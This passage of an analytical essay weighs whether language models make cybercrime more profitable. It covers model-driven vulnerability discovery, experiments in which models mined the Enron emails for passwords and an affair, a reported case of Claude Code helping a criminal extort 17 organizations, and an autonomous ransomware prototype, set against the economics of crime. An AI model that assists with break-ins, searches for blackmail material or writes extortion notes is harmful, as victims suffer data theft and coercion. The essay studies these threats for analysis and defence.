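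Models still produce false reports, though. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-report rate of about 30% when it used Mythos Preview and two other models on its own products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell as the company trained the models further on its systems.

These results weaken the original reason for attacking small programs, that models could exploit only easy targets. Suppose a $20,000 search, like the one of OpenBSD, produced a usable exploit for a program with 10 million users. At the invented 20 cents per user, the attacker would make a profit of $1.98 million. It would take 22,000 of the 500-user programs, at $90 each, to earn as much. Assuming a usable exploit is generous to the attacker, since the worst flaw found in OpenBSD could crash machines but not take them over. Even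 if the search cost ten times as much, though, the popular program would still be far more profitable.

Attackers may still turn to smaller programs if the popular ones become too well defended. Firefox's security fixes rose from 25 in January 2026 to 423 in April, according to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many patches as usual. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then gave them five findings, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. An attacker searching curl with a similar model would probably have found little too.

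### Who fixes the flaws

Developers can use the same models as attackers, and they don't have to build an exploit or reach any users. The developer of a Chrome extension could have spent about $1.35 to search it for flaws. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage in the short term, but they expect more benefit in the long run for defenders, who can fix flaws before releasing their code.

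This depends on developers running the search and acting on what they find, and many developers of small programs don't answer reports. After the Chrome test, only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the flaw. The Node.js researchers reported all 36 of their confirmed flaws and heard back from three maintainers. Of the two smart-contract developers, one didn't reply and the other had left no way to get in touch. Cheaper search seems unlikely to help the users of these programs unless somebody else can fix or remove them.

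In larger open-source projects, the problem is instead that models find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In the first month of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview produced more than 10,000 possible flaws of high or critical severity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. People had confirmed 1,726 as real. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them, according to company totals quoted on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026). Anthropic said that human review limited how fast it could report flaws.

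Maintainers need time to write and test patches, so a 6% fix rate soon after the reports doesn't prove neglect. But progress was still slow five months into the project, when VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings across 113 projects in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, so VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings were real. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* that it lowered several totals in November 2026 because many reported findings were duplicates.

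So the real backlog is smaller than the early totals, but maintainers still have to sort through the duplicates and false reports to find it. Errors are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker can try a doubtful exploit and move on if it fails, while a maintainer has to understand a report before changing code that other people rely on.

Anthropic chose many of these projects because much of the internet depends on them, so they aren't in the long tail if that means software with few users. Some have many users but only a few maintainers. Such a project is a better target than an obscure browser extension, because one exploit can reach many victims and may keep working for months. If cheap search does change which software criminals attack, they will probably target these projects before programs with a few hundred users.

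## Whether cheaper exploits mean more profitable crime

Carlini and colleagues also expect LLMs to increase how much criminals make from each victim after a break-in, by letting them tailor their threats to that victim. In the paper's value equation, making more money per victim makes an attack worth more.

### Many victims or close attention to each

Attackers have usually had to choose between targeting many people and tailoring an attack to a few. A fraudster can send one generic email to a million strangers, or research a single bank employee and write a message to fool that person. The research takes too much work to repeat a million times, so most people never face a skilled attacker who has studied them.

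Ransomware gangs work within this limit by encrypting every victim's files, but some victims have backups and others keep their files in the cloud. Carlini and colleagues think most people would pay more to keep a secret. Willison (2025) quotes an essay in which Nicholas Carlini gives the examples of having an affair, lying on a résumé and cheating in an exam. Few people have any one of these secrets, but Carlini thinks almost everyone has something a blackmailer could use. A model could read every file on a victim's computer, find the secret and write the demand.

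Using LLMs for blackmail would raise profits only if the models can find real secrets cheaply and victims will pay to keep them private. Carlini and colleagues tested the search for secrets but did not test whether victims would pay.

### Searching the Enron emails

The researchers used a public collection of half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its hits were correct. A standard tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. The model cost $60 to $100 and the standard tool cost $1.50. The researchers estimated that the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents and removing false hits cost nothing.

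The model had a larger advantage in some other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the standard tool found only 21 passwords. The number the model found changed by no more than about 6% in any language, so a gang could search files that none of its members can read.

Blackmail material is harder to find because the evidence may be spread over many messages. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's full set of emails at once and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly found that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably, and running Claude on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

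A $3,000 search would cost $20 per employee. Suppose one mailbox in 150 contains a usable secret and one in ten of the people threatened pays (the second figure is invented). The blackmailer would have to search 1,500 mailboxes, at a cost of $30,000, for each payment. Few private individuals could pay enough to cover that.

The cost has probably fallen a lot since then. A similar Claude model cost $3 per million input tokens in 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna now costs $0.10. If gpt-6-luna can do this task as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, the cost per payment would fall to about $1,000.

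The affair is a single case, and the researchers gave no error rate, so we don't know how many secrets the model missed or how often it would mistake a friendship for an affair. The emails are also over 20 years old, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that people now send passwords by email far less often. Because the collection is public, some of it may have been in the model's training data. Nobody asked the man for money, so we also don't know what he would have paid.

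The researchers had a model search a million pictures from the web. It flagged 210 as possible financial documents, but only 12 contained sensitive financial information. At about one cent per picture, the search would cost around $10,000, or over $800 per useful picture. A person's phone is a richer source. Among 540 photos taken by one of the researchers, models found relatives' addresses and dates of birth, and medical information on an invoice.

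In two other tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted on a compromised system. It filled in a $500 transfer on a real bank's website at a cost of about $3, but the bank's second confirmation step for new recipients would have stopped the transfer. It also changed the login code on five test web servers to record users' passwords, but failed to restart one of them.

### Tailored extortion outside the laboratory

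By the summer of 2025, a criminal was already using a model to tailor extortion to individual victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not encrypt anything.

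Claude helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and studied each victim's finances to set ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The ransom notes included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, along with threats based on the regulations in its industry. Claude also drew up "profit plans" with other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

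The case is good evidence that one person with a model can tailor extortion to many organizations in a short time. It is weak evidence about profit, because Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid. The median ransom payment in Verizon's data, almost $140,000, falls within the range of these demands, so there is no sign that tailoring raised the price, although victims often pay less than the first demand.

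In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University tested how much of an attack a model could run without a person. Their prototype uses a model to find sensitive files, decide what to do with them, write the necessary code and draft a ransom note. They tried it with two open-weight models on a home computer, a company server and an industrial controller, planting ten sensitive files for each run.

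The models found 63% and 69% of the planted files on average and produced a ransom note every time, but the larger model often refused to read out the contents of private files. In one run that the researchers describe in detail, this left the note without personal details. The smaller model made errors in its encryption code in seven of the eight runs where encryption otherwise worked. Most of these errors are fixable, but a few could make the files unrecoverable even if the victim pays.

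Raz and colleagues put the cost at about $0.70 per run, for 23,000 tokens at GPT-5's prices. That is about $30 per million tokens, but GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens and less for input, so the real cost per run was probably lower.

"LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits" concluded that criminals could profit from smaller victims and that personalized ransom notes would persuade more people to pay. The paper tested neither idea. Its prototype started on a machine that was already infected and did not include negotiation or payment.

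### What limits crime

Even if exploits were free, criminals would still have to choose victims and get money out of them. The Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argued long before LLM agents that this work limits crime far more than a shortage of possible attacks does. They wanted to explain why so many people neglect basic security, yet so few of them seem to come to harm.

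Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the condition that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attacks, must exceed the cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Attacks reach millions of people only when doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost. An attack fails this second condition if someone has to do separate work for each victim.

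Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that would work on a particular person therefore never happen.

Carlini and colleagues in effect claim that a model can now cheaply learn personal details, such as a dog's name, about each of a million people. But the total cost still rises with every victim. Reading a million mailboxes would cost $20 million at $20 per mailbox, or about $670,000 at gpt-6-luna's prices. Even the lower amount is more than a gang could recover if hardly anyone paid.

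Attackers also have to decide whom to spend this money on. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who puts effort into each target has to choose people worth much more than average, and few are. Ransom payments seem similarly concentrated. Raz and colleagues cite an average payout of over $2 million in 2025, more than 14 times Verizon's median. The figures come from different sources, but such a wide gap suggests that a few large victims provide much of the money.

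Rare targets are also hard to pick out. Suppose a fraction *d* of people would be profitable to attack, and a fraction *T* of attacks must succeed for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that, when *d* is small, the attacker needs a visible sign that is at least *T*/*d* times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else.

If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign an attacker uses to choose targets must be about 500 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses the term "false positives" for people who take up a scammer's effort and pay nothing.

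Herley's formula also shows how models could help criminals. If each attack cost a tenth as much, only one in 200 would have to succeed, and the sign would need to be only 50 times as common. A model that had read the victim's files might well find a sign that strong.

Then the criminal has to get the money. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords, which are easy to collect but hard to use because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves need "money mules", people who receive a stolen transfer and forward the money in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the number of mules limits the business more than the number of passwords does. Stolen logins sold for less than a penny per dollar in the account.

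This example is less relevant to modern ransomware because banks can't reverse cryptocurrency payments, though gangs still have to launder the money. Herley's figures are also old. He cites a market price of $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. If models let criminals earn much more from an ordinary person's computer, that price should rise.

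Some gangs don't need exploits. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims, warns senior partners at law firms that several groups are reading their online profiles and then phoning them with a tailored deception. Coveware says these groups are not hacking through firewalls or exploiting software flaws. They already attack many firms while studying each target closely, and cheaper exploits would save them nothing.

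### Which costs automation can cut

Much of the work after a break-in is reading, writing and talking, which models can do. The extortionist in Anthropic's account used Claude to sort files and set demands, and Raz and colleagues suggest that later versions of their prototype could negotiate. AI also helps before a break-in. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals use it mainly to research victims and write more convincing phishing emails, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

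In the earlier invented example, automating nine-tenths of the sorting and negotiating more than halved the cost per paying victim. Laundering's share of the total cost would then rise from about a quarter to about three-fifths. Laundering is harder to automate because it depends on accounts and people outside the gang's control. Models may still help launderers a little, since Anthropic's report also covers services that use AI to create false identities, which might make it easier to open accounts.

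Models may do even less to persuade victims that paying will work. Victims can test a decryption key they have paid for, but if they pay for silence, they can't check that the criminals deleted their copies of the data. Police who broke into the LockBit gang's systems found that criminals often keep the data of victims who have paid. Proofpoint reported that 22% of the British organizations that paid faced further extortion attempts.

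Competition is a particular problem for tailored blackmail, because the blackmailer sells only silence. If cheap models let more criminals search the same stolen files, buying one criminal's silence will be worth less to victims, who may become less willing to pay.

### Attacks and income in 2026

There are signs that criminals are using agents more. In late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining agent software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and that they were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

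We would expect this if agents have made ordinary attacks cheaper without making them more sophisticated. But three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both reports may be right, because the NCSC's examples of weaknesses include a forgotten access key, which an attacker can use without exploiting a software flaw.

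The number of recorded flaws has more than doubled. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, while another count put the whole of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searching, but found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

On these figures, the share of flaws that were exploited held steady while the total doubled, so the number exploited rose from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

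Other counts show smaller increases. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Cisco Talos researchers found recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. By this measure, the exploited share fell by about a third. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them.

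Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google attributes the increase mostly to attackers rapidly building exploits for selected high-risk flaws. One of its analysts told Greig (2026) that criminals may find it easier to use models on patches and published descriptions than to look for unknown flaws. If so, the one-day attacks that Fang and colleagues tested are closer to what criminals now do than a search for new flaws is.

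The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is less reliable than the number they exploit. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate this share, partly because more organizations can now add entries to the CVE catalogue, so the total can grow without software becoming less safe. Many of the new entries also come from defenders. By July, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws found with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

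Even an accurate count of exploited flaws wouldn't measure what criminals earned. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) describes decoy servers that VulnCheck set up to run a medical records program. Attackers started exploiting five newly catalogued flaws in it within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses. Attackers stole login details and installed backdoors, but the decoys held no patient records to ransom. None of the program's flaws were on the US government's list, which may help explain why that list has grown more slowly than VulnCheck's count.

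Ransomware gangs claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of 2026, up 6% from 4,381 a year earlier, according to a Bitdefender count in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Recorded flaws grew far faster. But the count relies on the gangs' own claims and ends before the rise that the NCSC reported.

It isn't clear what share of victims pay. Proofpoint puts the figure at 54% worldwide, but 69% of the victims in Verizon's data reported refusing, which leaves only 31% who may have paid. The two sources probably cover different organizations, but if the average payment were the same, gangs would earn almost three-quarters more at 54% than at 31%.

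Total ransom payments would be a more direct measure of whether crime has become more profitable. Annual figures usually appear early the following year, so the total for 2026 is unlikely before 2027. *Ransomware Payments Dropped Dramatically Last Year* (Scott, February 2025) reported that gangs took far less in 2024 than in 2023. Few criminals had capable agents then, so the fall is weak evidence about AI's effect, but it shows that ransom income can drop while hacking tools are improving.
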